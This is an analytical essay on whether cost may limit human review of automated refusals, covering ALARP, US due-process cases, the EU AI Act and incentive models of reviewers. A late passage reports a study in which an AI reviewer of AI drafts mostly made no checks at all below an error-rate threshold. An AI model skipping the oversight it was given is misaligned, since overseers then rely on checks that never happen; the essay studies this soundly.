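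HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) tells inspectors to expect good practice as a minimum, and not normally to accept less protection than it would provide. An employer may do something different if the result is at least as safe, but may not use cost-benefit analysis to undermine the standard. If good practice calls for a guard on a machine, for example, HSE expects the guard to be there however briefly the machine runs. A calculation for ten minutes' use might well show that the guard was not worth fitting, but HSE assumes that whoever adopted the standard has already weighed cost against risk. Relevant good practice therefore works rather like a mandate, because cost matters when a regulator recognises the standard and the individual employer can't reopen the question.

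HSE and the offshore industry also resist removing a precaution merely to save money. Suppose an oil platform's fire pump breaks down two years before the platform is due to close, and the operator calculates that a new pump would cost grossly more than two years of extra protection are worth. *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014), published by the trade body Oil & Gas UK, calls this argument "reverse ALARP" and rejects it. Its reasoning is that the operator installed the pump in the first place, so good practice must be to repair or replace it. The operator may go without the pump if the original reason for it has gone, for instance because the hazard no longer exists.

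That reasoning seems too broad, since companies install things for many reasons. HSE's own position has more exceptions. In *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a note on major hazards, since withdrawn, HSE expected that relaxing controls "will be exceptional", and it ruled out choosing a less protective option just because it was much cheaper. But HSE accepts that an employer may drop from a higher standard it set for itself to the recognised one. It also accepts a relaxation if sound evidence shows that the hazard is significantly less dangerous than people thought, as long as the new arrangements still satisfy ALARP.

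Under the same approach, a lender that had always reviewed refusals near the cutoff could not stop just because underwriters' wages had gone up. It could stop if it showed that its system now made far fewer mistakes, and this exception is large because systems are improving so quickly. It could also stop if nobody had ever recognised those reviews as good practice. That would usually be easy to argue at the moment, because the technical standard for oversight under the AI Act was still a draft in April 2026. Until a regulator recognises some amount of review as the standard, the rule against reverse ALARP will protect few reviews.

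There is another reason to doubt that ALARP would always favour reviewers. When HSE decides what counts as good practice, it prefers to eliminate a hazard or control it by physical engineering, and it tries to minimise the need for procedural controls, which depend on people following a procedure. Human review is a procedural control, so a regulator with HSE's preferences would probably tell the lender to fix its scoring system first and use reviewers for the errors that remained. Oil & Gas UK also note that adopting a cheap measure can make a more expensive one no longer reasonably practicable. For example, if an automatic check for misread salaries removed half the wrong refusals, the benefit of reviewing the rest would be about half as large.

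### A formula for review

These pieces give a rule for deciding whether a person should review a case. The expected benefit of a review is again the probability that the decision is wrong (p), times the catch rate (d), times the loss from an uncorrected error (L). If c is the cost of the review, ALARP allows the organisation to refuse it only when c divided by that benefit is greater than the disproportion factor, F. Rearranged, the rule is to review the case if

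F × p × d × L ≥ c

None of the guidance from HSE, the ICO or the Dutch data protection authority described here uses this formula to set rates of AI review. The formula adapts HSE's test to a subject HSE does not regulate. HSE protects people from death, injury and ill health caused by work activities, and it is still developing its approach to AI. Its board noted in January 2026 that employers already have to identify and manage the risks AI creates in their workplaces (minutes in HSE, 2026), but a refused loan is not a workplace risk. The factors in the examples below also come from decisions about deaths, and there is no strong reason to think they suit credit.

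The numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose 1% of a lender's refusals are wrong, a reviewer catches 40% of the wrong ones, an uncorrected error costs the applicant £500, and a review costs £4. The benefit of reviewing one refusal is 0.01 × 0.4 × £500, or £2. With F = 1, which is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the lender does not have to review, because £2 is less than £4. With F = 3, the weighted benefit is £6, so the lender must review.

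Solving for p gives the error probability at which review becomes compulsory:

p = c ÷ (F × d × L) = 4 ÷ (3 × 0.4 × 500) ≈ 0.67%

When F = 1, the break-even error probability is 2%. Tripling F lowers it to 0.67%, so the only cases added to review are those with an error probability between 0.67% and 2%.

The rule directs reviewers to the riskiest files. The table shows how it would apply to 10,000 refusals, assuming the same catch rate, loss and cost throughout.

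| Refused applicants | Files | Chance that a refusal is wrong | Wrong refusals | Benefit of one review | Review at F = 1? | Review at F = 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far below the cutoff | 6,000 | 0.2% | 12 | £0.40 | No | No |
| Somewhat below the cutoff | 3,000 | 1% | 30 | £2 | No | Yes |
| Near the cutoff, with irregular income | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | £20 | Yes | Yes |

With F = 3, the lender reviews 4,000 files at a cost of £16,000. Those files contain 130 of the 142 wrong refusals, and reviewers correct 52 of them. Reviewing the other 6,000 files would cost another £24,000 and correct about five more errors, or roughly £5,000 per correction. Those reviews would become compulsory only with a factor of 10, the highest that HSE has used as a rule of thumb. Otherwise, the floor would not cover the 12 people wrongly refused in that group, who would have to rely on a right to ask for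 review.

The result depends heavily on who draws up the groups. If the lender treated all 10,000 refusals as one group, the average error rate would be 1.42% and the benefit of a review would be £2.84. With F = 1 it would review none of them, not even the refusals of applicants with irregular incomes, one in ten of which were wrong. With F = 3 it would have to review all 10,000. A lender could choose whichever grouping required the least review, so a regulator would need to specify the groups or at least check them.

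Reviewers can also wrongly overturn correct refusals. Suppose they do this to 1% of correct refusals and each mistake costs £100, or about £1 per file reviewed. If the lender bears the loss, the cost of reviewing an applicant in the middle group rises to about £5, which is still less than the weighted benefit of £6. But if the loss falls on borrowers who take on loans they can't repay, it reduces the benefit of review from £2 to about £1. The weighted benefit is then about £3, and the lender need not review. Oil & Gas UK similarly warn about safety measures that move a risk to somebody else, such as a valve that protects a platform's crew but endangers the divers who install it.

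HSE says that employers ought to test how far their conclusions depend on their assumptions, particularly if they are using cost-benefit analysis to argue against a precaution. A lender should do the same when nobody knows p. If it can say only that between 0.5% and 2% of its refusals in the middle group are wrong, the weighted benefit of a review is between £3 and £12. Because the lender bears the burden of proof, that range should not be enough to avoid review. The lender would have to collect better evidence, perhaps by having experienced underwriters decide a sample of refused applications from scratch.

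### What a wrongful refusal is worth

L is the weakest part of the formula. Deaths have an official value with a long record of use. HSE values injuries by how seriously society rates them relative to death, currently £45,600 for an injury that keeps someone off work for at least a week and £1,300 for a shorter absence. Neither figure helps much in valuing a refused loan or a suspended account.

Safety analysts have other units for harm short of death. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Health and wellbeing approaches* (2026) recommends the value of preventing a fatality where the main outcome is fewer deaths, life-years where a measure changes how long people live, and quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs) where it also affects their day-to-day health. One QALY is a year in perfect health. QALYs could work for some automated decisions. If a benefits office wrongly stops someone's payments, and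 the resulting anxiety lowers their quality of life by a tenth for three months, they lose 0.025 of a QALY, which is worth £1,750 at an assumed £70,000 per QALY. With the same error rate, catch rate and review cost as before, the benefit of a review is £7, so the office would have to review even with F = 1.

For a refused loan, most of the loss is financial. A wrongly refused applicant might borrow elsewhere at £240 more in interest and spend five hours on new applications, worth perhaps £75, for a total of £315. If only these losses count, the weighted benefit of reviewing a refusal in the middle group is £3.78, just under the £4 cost, so the lender does not have to review any of the group. The earlier figure of £500 includes another £185 for distress and embarrassment. Whether 3,000 people get a review therefore depends on the value given to distress and embarrassment, which is the hardest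 loss to measure and the one a lender would find easiest to leave out.

*Managing risks to the public*, the UK government's guidance for officials appraising policies, recommends wider use of evidence-based values for deaths and other harms, and supports further studies because the right value varies with context. Researchers could survey people on what they would pay to reduce their chance of being wrongly refused credit, much as the value of preventing a fatality reflects what people would pay for a small reduction in risk. The guidance expects better values to increase protection in some areas and reduce it where the benefits do not justify the costs, so lenders might have less to review.

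Lost dignity is a harder problem. If the harm is that a machine decided something important about a person and nobody listened to them, it occurs whether or not the decision was right. The formula misses it entirely, because it counts only errors. One could add a term, D, for what it is worth to someone to have a person consider their case:

F × (p × d × L + D) ≥ c

Even a tiny value of D changes the result. With F = 3, the 6,000 applicants far below the cutoff in the table get no review. If D is 94 pence, they all get one, and the floor becomes universal review. A regulator could hardly defend a rule that moved from reviewing 40% of cases to 100% because of so small a sum, especially as nobody could measure it to the nearest pound. A silent check of the file would also probably not give the applicant any of this value, since she would presumably have to know about the review and have a chance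 to speak.

One response is to stop pricing the harm. *Valuing Global Safety* (Little and MacLennan, 2026) discusses when monetary valuation is useful and covers both cost-effectiveness and cost-benefit analysis. A cost-effectiveness approach would take the reviewers' hours as fixed and assign them where they would correct the most errors. The lender in the table would start with applicants who have irregular incomes, then move to groups where review corrects fewer errors. This doesn't require a value for L as long as the errors are similarly serious. But someone still has to decide how many hours to provide, and a lender under competitive pressure will want to cut them.

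HSE has dealt with values that its calculations miss by considering them separately. In 1993 four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay. The historic risk of death in such activities was low, and the government normally reserved licensing for much more dangerous ones. It nevertheless introduced a licensing scheme for companies that provide adventure activities, after a public consultation confirmed that people wanted one. HSE cites this as a case in which "societal concerns" outweighed individual risk and cost-benefit analysis. A regulator could similarly declare it good practice for a person to decide certain cases, such as whether to stop someone's benefits, regardless of the formula's result, and use the formula to allocate reviewers' time among the remaining cases.

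## Legal disputes over whether cost may count

Long before computers made such decisions, courts were arguing about whether officials could stop someone's benefits without first hearing from them. Similar disputes followed over workplace safety, medical devices and the AI Act. Broadly, one side wanted a duty that cost could not limit, and the other wanted to weigh the cost of protection against its benefit. The side that wanted to exclude cost clearly won only on medical devices. Some consultants then told device manufacturers to put their cost-benefit analysis in a separate document.

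### Hearings before benefits stop

The US Constitution forbids the government to take a person's property without "due process of law", and courts decide how much process that requires. The Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) concerned New York City residents who had lost or were about to lose their welfare payments. City staff already reviewed these cases in several steps. A caseworker had to discuss any doubts with the recipient, a supervisor had to agree that payments should end, and a more senior official would review the file if the recipient asked within seven days. The recipient could send that official a written statement but could not appear in person. A full hearing was available only after the payments had stopped.

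The city argued that stopping payments promptly saved public money and staff time, especially as most people did not challenge the decision. The Court still required a hearing before payments stopped. An impartial official had to preside and give reasons, and recipients had to be able to present their case orally, question adverse witnesses and bring a lawyer if they had one. The Court was mainly worried that a destitute person whom the city wrongly cut off would have nothing to live on while waiting for a later hearing.

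In *Goldberg*, the Court took cost into account. It accepted that hearings would cost more and that the city probably couldn't recover money it paid to ineligible people in the meantime, but found that the recipient's need and the state's own interest in avoiding mistakes outweighed the expense. The case also shows that reading a person's file is different from hearing the person. Up to three officials might have considered a recipient's case, but the procedure still failed because the recipient could not speak to the one who made the final decision.

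Six years later the Court weighed the same considerations and reached the opposite result in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976) reproduces. Eldridge was receiving disability benefits when a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote to him that his disability appeared to have ended. He disagreed in writing, but his benefits were stopped. He could have had a hearing afterwards, but the whole process took more than a year. Eldridge argued that *Goldberg* entitled him to a hearing before his benefits stopped. The government replied that disability benefits are not based on financial need, and that the decision depended mainly on medical evidence, not on whether officials believed the claimant.

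Two lower courts agreed with Eldridge, but the Supreme Court reversed them. It set out three factors for deciding how much process is due:

- the private interest that the decision affects;
- the risk of error under the existing procedure, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the financial and administrative burden of those safeguards.

On the first factor, the Court thought a disabled worker would usually suffer less than a welfare recipient, though it admitted the hardship could be significant. On the second, it found that doctors' reports could be assessed well on paper, and that claimants could see the evidence and respond in writing. On the third, it expected nearly everyone to demand a hearing if benefits continued until the hearing took place. The Court held that cost must count, though cost alone was not "a controlling weight".

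These factors closely resemble the expected-loss formula for a review floor. The private interest corresponds to the loss (L), the risk of error to p, and the government's burden to the cost (c). The value of an extra safeguard depends on its catch rate (d). But *Mathews* has no disproportion factor, so a court can reject a safeguard whose cost exceeds its benefit by any amount. The Court also gave "substantial weight" to officials' good-faith judgement that their procedures were fair. When the evidence is poor, *Mathews* therefore tends to favour the agency, whereas the burden of proof under ALARP favours the person at risk.

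The evidence in *Mathews* was poor. The parties' figures for how often decisions were reversed ranged from 3.3% overall to 58.6% of the reconsideration decisions that people appealed. Suppose, using invented figures, that a hearing corrects 80% of errors, wrongly interrupting someone's benefits does $2,000 of harm, and a hearing costs $400, including the benefits paid in the meantime. If 3.3% of decisions are wrong, a hearing prevents about $53 of harm on average, which is less than it costs. If 58.6% are wrong, it prevents about $938, which is more than it costs.

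Neither rate was a reliable measure of error. Claimants could submit new evidence on appeal, so a reversal did not prove the original decision wrong. The overall rate would also miss anyone wrongly cut off who never appealed. The higher rate came only from people who had persisted through an earlier stage of review. If almost everyone asked for a hearing, as the Court expected, many more weak cases would reach one and the reversal rate would presumably fall. In lending, too, the error rate among applicants who request a review is weak evidence of the rate among those who don't.

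In *Mathews*, the Court considered "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions", so a claimant whose disability turned on disputed testimony would get the same paper procedure as one with a clear X-ray. A lender's calculation also groups people in this way, but here the grouping can help an individual as well as hurt her. *Mathews* left *Goldberg* in place, so a welfare recipient is entitled to a hearing even if her own case is hopeless, and officials cannot refuse it by recalculating the cost for her. As with relevant good practice under ALARP, cost matters when the court sets the rule for a whole category of people, but not in the individual case.

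### The challenge to "reasonably practicable"

The European Commission challenged the British safety test before the European Court of Justice in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007), case C-127/05. A 1989 directive requires employers to ensure workers' safety and health "in every aspect related to the work". Britain relied on its existing law, which limits this duty to what is reasonably practicable. The Commission argued that employers should be responsible for any harm to workers' health, apart from harm caused by the exceptional events that the directive allows for. It added that weighing the cost of precautions conflicted with the directive's preamble, under which safety should not be "subordinated to purely economic considerations".

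Britain replied that no employer can guarantee a workplace without risk, and that its gross disproportion test gave employers only a narrow defence.

The Commission accepted that an employer might decide that a risk was too small to need precautions, as long as the employer remained responsible for any accident. An equivalent rule for lending would let lenders review as few refusals as they liked but make them compensate every applicant they wrongly refused. A lender would then have a reason to review a file whenever the review cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent. But to claim compensation, applicants would have to know that they had been wrongly refused, and they usually can't find that out.

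The Court dismissed the Commission's case. It held that the directive does not require employers to be liable without fault. It also held that the Commission had not proved that the British clause unlawfully narrowed employers' duty, partly because the Commission had never clearly explained what the duty contained. The Commission had pointed out that Britain and Ireland asked for the clause during negotiations on the directive and were refused. The Court found that the request reflected a worry about how common-law judges would read an absolute duty, so the refusal did not establish liability without fault.

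The judgment does not settle whether an employer may refuse a precaution because of its cost. Advocate General Mengozzi addressed that question in a non-binding opinion before the Court ruled. *Being reasonable* (McDonald, 2007) explains that he also recommended dismissing the case but considered the British test incompatible with the directive. He thought the test should be whether it was "technically feasible" to eliminate or reduce the risk. Britain said that the cost-benefit test rarely favours employers in practice, but for Mengozzi this made no difference.

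The Court found only that the Commission had not proved its case, but both sides overstated the result. HSE's press release *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007) announced that the Court had "upheld" the British phrase. *ETUC fears for recent ECJ judgement on workers’ health and safety* (2007), from the trade-union research institute ETUI-REHS, also overstated the ruling, reporting with concern that it let financial considerations limit the employer's duty. The Law Society of Scotland's *The oracle has spoken* was more accurate in complaining of "Delphic obscurity". McDonald expected the Court to accept Mengozzi's view if the Commission brought a new case on that basis. Britain has since left the EU, so a new case against it is very unlikely.

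Britain had also defended its test by citing accident rates that were among the lowest in the EU. In *“Reasonably practicable” clause flouts the framework directive*, published shortly before the judgment, ETUI-REHS replied that employers report only some of their accidents. It cited an HSE estimate of about 1,300 accidents causing at least three days' incapacity per 100,000 workers, compared with 412 in employers' reports. The institute conceded that no one could credit or blame a single clause for the performance of a whole safety system, which seems right.

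Its court cases are more informative. In *Latimer v AEC* (1953), cost clearly limited the protection: an employer did not have to keep workers off a floor slippery with oil, because the risk of a fall did not justify the loss from shutting the works. In *R v HTM* (2006), two road workers died when they moved a 9.1-metre lighting tower into power cables 7.5 metres above the ground. The employer had trained them and put instructions on the tower, and the courts acquitted it without asking whether it should have used shorter towers. Cost played no part in that acquittal, so the case is weak evidence against weighing cost. But it does suggest a defence for token review. A lender might argue that it could not have foreseen its underwriters approving refusals unread, because it had trained them and told them to read every file.

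### "As far as possible" for medical devices

EU law requires manufacturers of medical devices to reduce risks "as far as possible". ISO 14971, the international standard on managing those risks, treated this as similar to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), so manufacturers could consider cost. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) reports that the Commission objected in 2010. The standard's 2012 European edition then made clear that manufacturers had to reduce all risks as far as possible "without there being room for economic considerations".

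That left manufacturers with no obvious point at which to stop adding tests and safeguards, because one more is nearly always possible. The bodies that certify devices reported that they were unsure how much risk reduction was enough for a product to go on sale. In practice, a manufacturer could satisfy the rule by showing that its precautions were "state of the art", which in this field seems to mean roughly current good practice. Manufacturers presumably consider cost when they develop those practices, so cost probably still influenced the level of safety, but no one had to justify that influence.

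A trade publication advised manufacturers to put economic considerations in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino treat this as evidence that an absolute standard encourages concealment. The advice does not show how many manufacturers followed it, but the incentive is easy to understand. A lender under a rights-based mandate would be unwise to record that it gives reviewers forty seconds per file because a minute would cost too much. It could still set that limit without recording the reason, which would leave a regulator with no calculation to check.

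The EU's 2017 medical device regulation defines reducing risks "as far as possible" as reducing them as far as one can without worsening the balance between a device's benefits and its risks. For example, a manufacturer need not reduce the power of an electrosurgical tool so far that it no longer works. The definition takes account of lost usefulness but does not mention expense. The two would be hard to separate for human review. A lender could claim that review makes emergency loans arrive too late to be useful, when they are late because it employs two reviewers instead of ten.

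### Acceptable risk in the AI Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act used the same phrase without the definition. Article 9 would have required risks from a high-risk system to be reduced "as far as possible" through design and development, and the remaining risk to be "acceptable". Parliament's amendments of June 2023 would instead have required the remaining risk to be "reasonably judged" acceptable, risks to be reduced "as far as technically feasible", and measures to be "appropriate and targeted". The Council, which represents national governments, proposed to limit the duty to the risks "most likely to occur" and to those that providers could reasonably mitigate.

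Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred Parliament's approach. They argued that firms would respond to an impossible standard by stopping at an arbitrary point and calling it the state of the art. If that meant copying the largest technology companies, competition could lower the standard for everyone. They cited reports from early 2023 that Google would "recalibrate" the risk it accepted from AI to keep up with OpenAI. Under a reasonableness test, a firm would instead have to consider how likely and how severe the harm was, what a precaution would cost, and how much the precaution would reduce the system's usefulness, and then defend its answer.

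Fraser and Bello y Villarino recognise the obvious objection that commercial providers have an interest in resolving every uncertainty in favour of lower costs. Engineers also have no particular authority to decide how much risk to other people's rights is acceptable. They answer that risk and cost should not have equal weight, that regulators should issue guidance, and that affected groups should have a say. They suggest ALARP, which already gives risk more weight, as a possible "third way" between the drafts. Their argument is persuasive about the dangers of hiding cost, but it depends on a regulator with the time and expertise to check the firms' reasoning. Without one, a lender could openly make a calculation that looked reasonable but was just as self-serving as a hidden one.

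The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 combines the drafts. Article 9(5) requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", without Parliament's word "reasonably". The provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design and development as far as "technically feasible", as Parliament wanted. Article 9(3) uses the Council's text to limit the whole article to risks that the provider may "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or technical information. None of these paragraphs mentions cost.

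The phrase "technically feasible" was an odd win for supporters of cost-benefit analysis, because Mengozzi had used it for a test that excludes cost. Fraser and Bello y Villarino acknowledged that other references to reasonableness would have to soften it, and the adopted text kept only some of the references that Parliament proposed. A court could plausibly read Article 9 as either allowing or excluding considerations of cost. The phrase also applies to the system's design, whereas human oversight fits more naturally under the next item in the list, which requires "adequate" mitigation and control measures, "where appropriate", for risks that the provider cannot eliminate. On that reading, the Act leaves more room to consider cost when providers arrange for people to catch a system's errors than when they fix the system itself.

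### Being heard, and who pays for it

Whether cost ought to count depends partly on what review is for. One view is that a person facing a serious loss should be able to answer the case against them, even if the decision turns out to be right. *Mathews* itself quotes an earlier judge's statement that this right is "a principle basic to our society". On this view, a lender wrongs an applicant if it refuses to hear her because her case is probably hopeless, even if its error rate is low.

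American law supports this view less firmly than the quotation suggests. In *Goldberg* the Court wrote about dignity, but mainly to explain why the state provides welfare. It said the hearing had "one function only", to protect recipients from wrongly losing their benefits. If a hearing's only purpose is accuracy, a court can dispense with the hearing when a paper procedure is accurate enough, which is roughly what happened in *Mathews*.

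A better argument for the mandate is that contesting a decision also improves accuracy, in ways a calculation may miss. An applicant may know why her income fell last year when nothing in the file explains it. *Goldberg* makes the related point that someone speaking in person can respond to whatever the official seems to think important. The number of errors reviewers catch from the file alone would therefore understate the number they could catch after hearing from the applicant. One successful challenge can also reveal a fault that affects thousands of people, such as treating maternity leave as unemployment. A formula that counts only the challenger's loss omits the benefit to everyone else affected.

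But reviewers' time is limited. The Court in *Mathews* warned that the cost of protecting people who are probably ineligible might come "out of the pockets of the deserving". Suppose a benefits office has 1,000 hours of reviewers' time a month, and 5% of its decisions to stop payments are wrong. If a hearing takes two hours and corrects 80% of errors, the office can hold 500 hearings and correct 20 wrong decisions. If a file check takes 15 minutes and corrects 40%, the office can check 4,000 files and correct 80. Holding hearings instead of checking files would leave 60 more people a month wrongly without benefits.

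Supporters of a mandate can reply that the example treats the 1,000 hours as fixed. A legal right to a hearing might force the office to hire more staff, while a rule that only allocates existing hours gives it no reason to. This reply is stronger against a private lender, because the money it saves by cutting review may go to shareholders instead of other applicants. ETUI-REHS made a more basic objection about workplace safety: any such calculation assumes that above a certain cost a life is no longer worth protecting. But that objection would count against any rule, since an employer has to stop adding precautions at some point, as even the Commission accepted, and some risk will remain.

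Those who want to weigh cost can argue that private firms' costs matter too. Fraser and Bello y Villarino note that a firm will probably pass the cost of precautions on to the public, and expensive review could raise interest rates or make small loans unprofitable. Justice Black, dissenting in *Goldberg*, predicted that if officials could not easily stop welfare payments, they would investigate new claimants exhaustively before paying them anything, so "many will never get on the rolls". A lender might likewise use an online eligibility checker to discourage doubtful applicants, so that it never formally refuses them or owes them a review. Black offered no evidence, but the incentive is real, and a mandate that covered only formal refusals would not address it.

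Scarce resources are a convincing reason not to offer everyone unlimited review, but a much weaker reason to refuse a modest guarantee to people who stand to lose a great deal. Before his benefits stopped, Eldridge got reasons, access to the evidence and a chance to reply, which together cost far less than a hearing. Whether that is enough depends on the person. In *Goldberg* the Court thought written replies unrealistic for most welfare recipients, who often lacked the education to write effectively and could not pay for help. A ten-minute telephone call with someone who has the authority to stop the decision would cost about €5 if staff cost €30 an hour, and might suit many of them better than a form or a hearing.

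## Models of review under competition

A duty to review refusals changes what a lender does only if breaking the duty costs more than obeying it. The examples here use invented figures to show when that is likely. The lender in them seeks only to maximize its expected profit and refuses 10,000 applicants a year. It decides how long its underwriters spend on each file and, to begin with, loses nothing when it wrongly refuses someone. Real lenders also worry about their reputation, and some managers want to do the job properly, so the examples show the direction of the financial pressure, not how any particular lender behaves.

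### When token review pays

Take a strict rights-based mandate, under which a person must meaningfully review every refusal. An underwriter who earns £36 an hour costs a penny a second. A careful review of 400 seconds therefore costs £4, while a five-second glance costs £0.05. Both leave the same record, which is that a named person approved the refusal. The lender saves £3.95 a file by choosing the glance, or £39,500 a year, so it reviews properly only if

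chance of detection × fine per file > £3.95

If the regulator has a one in ten chance of finding out, the fine must exceed £39.50 a file, or £395,000 for the year. If the chance is one in 100, it must exceed £3.95 million. The GDPR's maximum fine is higher than either sum, but the lender will respond to the fine it expects.

Raising fines may deter less than the formula suggests, because the regulator also chooses how often to inspect. Suppose an inspection costs the regulator £20,000, and it values catching a cheating lender at £100,000. Inspections are then worthwhile only if at least one lender in five is cheating. In the standard model, called an inspection game, the cheating rate settles at one lender in five, and the regulator inspects just often enough to keep it there. With a fine of £395,000, it inspects one lender in ten. If lawmakers double the fine, it inspects one in twenty,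 and one lender in five still cheats. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) discusses this "paradox of penalties" and cites laboratory experiments in which higher penalties reduced inspection, as predicted, but also affected offenders more than the theory predicts. Higher fines therefore probably deter some token review. They would deter more if the regulator committed itself to a fixed number of inspections.

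The definition of "meaningful" may matter more than the fine, because if a five-second glance satisfies the law, the expected fine for it is zero. The table gives the cheapest way to comply under each of four possible definitions, assuming that reviewers need the full 400 seconds to catch 40% of errors.

| What counts as meaningful review | Cheapest way to comply | Cost per refusal |
|---|---|---|
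| A person approves each refusal | A five-second glance | £0.05 |
| The person also has training, authority and access to the whole file | A five-second glance by a trained underwriter | £0.05, plus training |
| The review lasts at least two minutes | Keep the file open for two minutes | £1.20 |
| Reviewers catch at least 40% of the errors in test files | A 400-second review | £4, plus the cost of the tests |

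European regulators go beyond the second definition by requiring the reviewer to actually consider the relevant data. But an inspector who sees only job descriptions and access records could not easily tell whether the reviewer had done so.

A lender that qualifies for one of the GDPR's exceptions can automate its refusals and carefully review only the files of applicants who ask. If 3% of refused applicants ask, this costs an average of £0.12 per refusal, only seven pence more than glancing at every file, and carries much less risk of a fine. Applicants who have asked for a review can also complain about a bad one, so a token review is presumably more likely to be detected in these cases. The sketch therefore predicts that token review will be most common where the law removes these exceptions, as the platform work directive does for suspended accounts.

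Two of the assumptions may make the lender look worse than it is. A wrong refusal costs the lender the profit it would have made on the loan. If each corrected refusal earns £150 in profit and 1% of refusals are wrong, a careful review is worth £0.60 to the lender, and the expected fine needs to exceed only £3.35. The sketch also treats the system's error rate as fixed. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, instead let the manufacturer choose how accurate to make the system, and ask how the law should divide liability between manufacturer and user. If a rule penalises only the lender, the manufacturer has a reason to improve its system only if lenders will pay for the improvement.

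### Why reviewers stop looking

So far the lender has wanted token review and the underwriters have gone along with it. In most published models, by contrast, the organisation wants careful work and the reviewer would rather not do it.

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether a person or an AI should have the final say. The person can work to find out which option is best, and the AI finds out by itself with probability E. The person gains b if her preferred option goes ahead, and a fraction β of that if the AI's preferred option does. She works until the burden of a little more effort would outweigh the gain. Her gain from succeeding is (1 − Eβ)b if she has the final say and (1 − E)b if the AI does. In the simplest version, b is 1 and her effort, on a scale from 0 to 1, equals this gain. If E is 0.9 and β is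 0.5, her effort is 0.55 with the final say and 0.10 without it. If E rises to 0.99, these figures fall to about 0.51 and 0.01.

This supports the regulators' insistence that reviewers have real authority. But in both cases effort falls as the AI improves, which Athey and colleagues call falling "asleep at the wheel". Authority also helps only because the person cares which option is chosen. If β is 1, the AI's choice suits her as well as her own, and authority adds nothing. An underwriter with no stake in a stranger's loan may be close to that position. The model also includes a pressure to remove people. Once the AI is reliable enough relative to how well the person's choices serve the organisation, the organisation does better by giving the AI authority, however hard the person would have worked. Before that point, it may prefer a less reliable AI because people then keep making an effort.

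Paying reviewers for accuracy becomes very expensive as systems improve. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the "human-AI contracting paradox". Suppose careful reading costs an underwriter £1 of effort per file and raises her chance of correcting a wrong refusal from zero to 40%. If 1% of refusals are wrong, careful reading corrects only 0.4% of all refusals. A bonus for each correct decision would have to be £250 to be worth the effort, and she would collect it on nearly every file. If the error rate fell to 0.3%, the bonus would have to be £833.

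Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that this problem is general. If pay rises linearly with accuracy, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. More elaborate schemes that depend only on whether final decisions are correct may slow this growth but cannot stop it. By contrast, a £250 bonus for each error found would average only £1 a file. However, the lender would need to know which reversals were right, and underwriters would be tempted to overturn sound refusals.

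Review may also disappear suddenly. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task herself or give it to an AI, with or without checking the result. She decides whether to check by a rule that resembles the formula for a review floor, except that her own stake replaces the harm to the applicant. Very small differences in her ability to verify can lead to sharply different behaviour, including a jump to accepting the AI's work unchecked, even without automation bias. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) similarly concludes that people may rationally defer to an AI because overriding it is not worth the effort, and proposes a bonus for independent decisions.

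AI reviewers can behave in much the same way. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer that checked AI drafts. The reviewer had the true error rate and could make up to nine lookups, enough to cover every line. In 96% of 120 reviews it made either no lookups or all nine, switching from none to nine at an error rate somewhere between 2% and 5%. Partial checks would have been useful, since three lookups caught 48% of defective drafts. The result is not direct evidence about people, but a lender with an error rate of 1% that replaced its underwriters with such a reviewer might get no checking.

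Counting reviewers will not reveal these problems. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) models academic peer review and finds that when AI can write a passable report, less conscientious people accept reviews they would previously have declined. The number of willing reviewers rises, but their average effort falls.

Whether an organisation wants careful review depends on whom errors harm. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) finds that a firm wants more human effort per project than its workers choose to give, which contradicts the sketch. Both can hold if approvals and refusals are treated separately. A lender that wrongly approves a loan may lose the whole sum, so it wants underwriters to check approvals carefully. A wrong refusal mostly harms the applicant. The sketch therefore describes refusals better, while the published models better describe approvals.

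*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) considers penalties that a professional firm accepts by contract. Clients cannot tell from the firm's work whether its staff could still catch an AI's mistakes, and records of training or appointments are poor evidence. The firm can demonstrate this ability by promising to pay if its work fails. The payment must be at least the client's loss divided by the chance of proving the failure, so if clients can prove half of all failures, the firm must promise at least twice the loss. The fine for token review follows the same logic.

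Courts may refuse to enforce a promise to pay more than the loss. Bauer assumes that they enforce it only where such promises already work in the market, which produces two stable outcomes. With figures chosen to represent England, courts end up enforcing either four times the loss or only the loss, with a tipping point at 1.77 times. If insurers withdraw cover for long enough, and firms can credibly promise only 1.5 times the loss, the market tips to the lower outcome and stays there even after cover returns. The market recovers from a withdrawal lasting one period.

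That is a weak reason to worry that review, once lost, will be hard to restore, because Bauer knows of no court that has recognised the legal interest the model depends on. Bauer also runs a compliance firm, as the paper discloses. And a refused applicant has no contract with the lender in which to demand such a promise.

### How a review floor shrinks

Under a review floor, the lender can lawfully reduce review. In the earlier example, the lender wrongly refused 1% of the 3,000 applicants somewhat below the cutoff. Reviewers caught 40% of those errors, and the weighted benefit of a review was £6, compared with a cost of £4. If a better system reduces the error rate to 0.3%, the benefit falls to £1.80, below the cost, and the whole group loses its reviews.

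This is not necessarily a failure. Before the improvement, the lender wrongly refused 30 of these applicants and reviewers corrected 12 of those decisions, leaving 18 people wrongly refused. Afterwards, the lender wrongly refuses nine and corrects none, so fewer people end up wrongly refused and the lender saves £12,000. Someone who cares only about errors should not object to this, though someone who values a hearing for its own sake still would.

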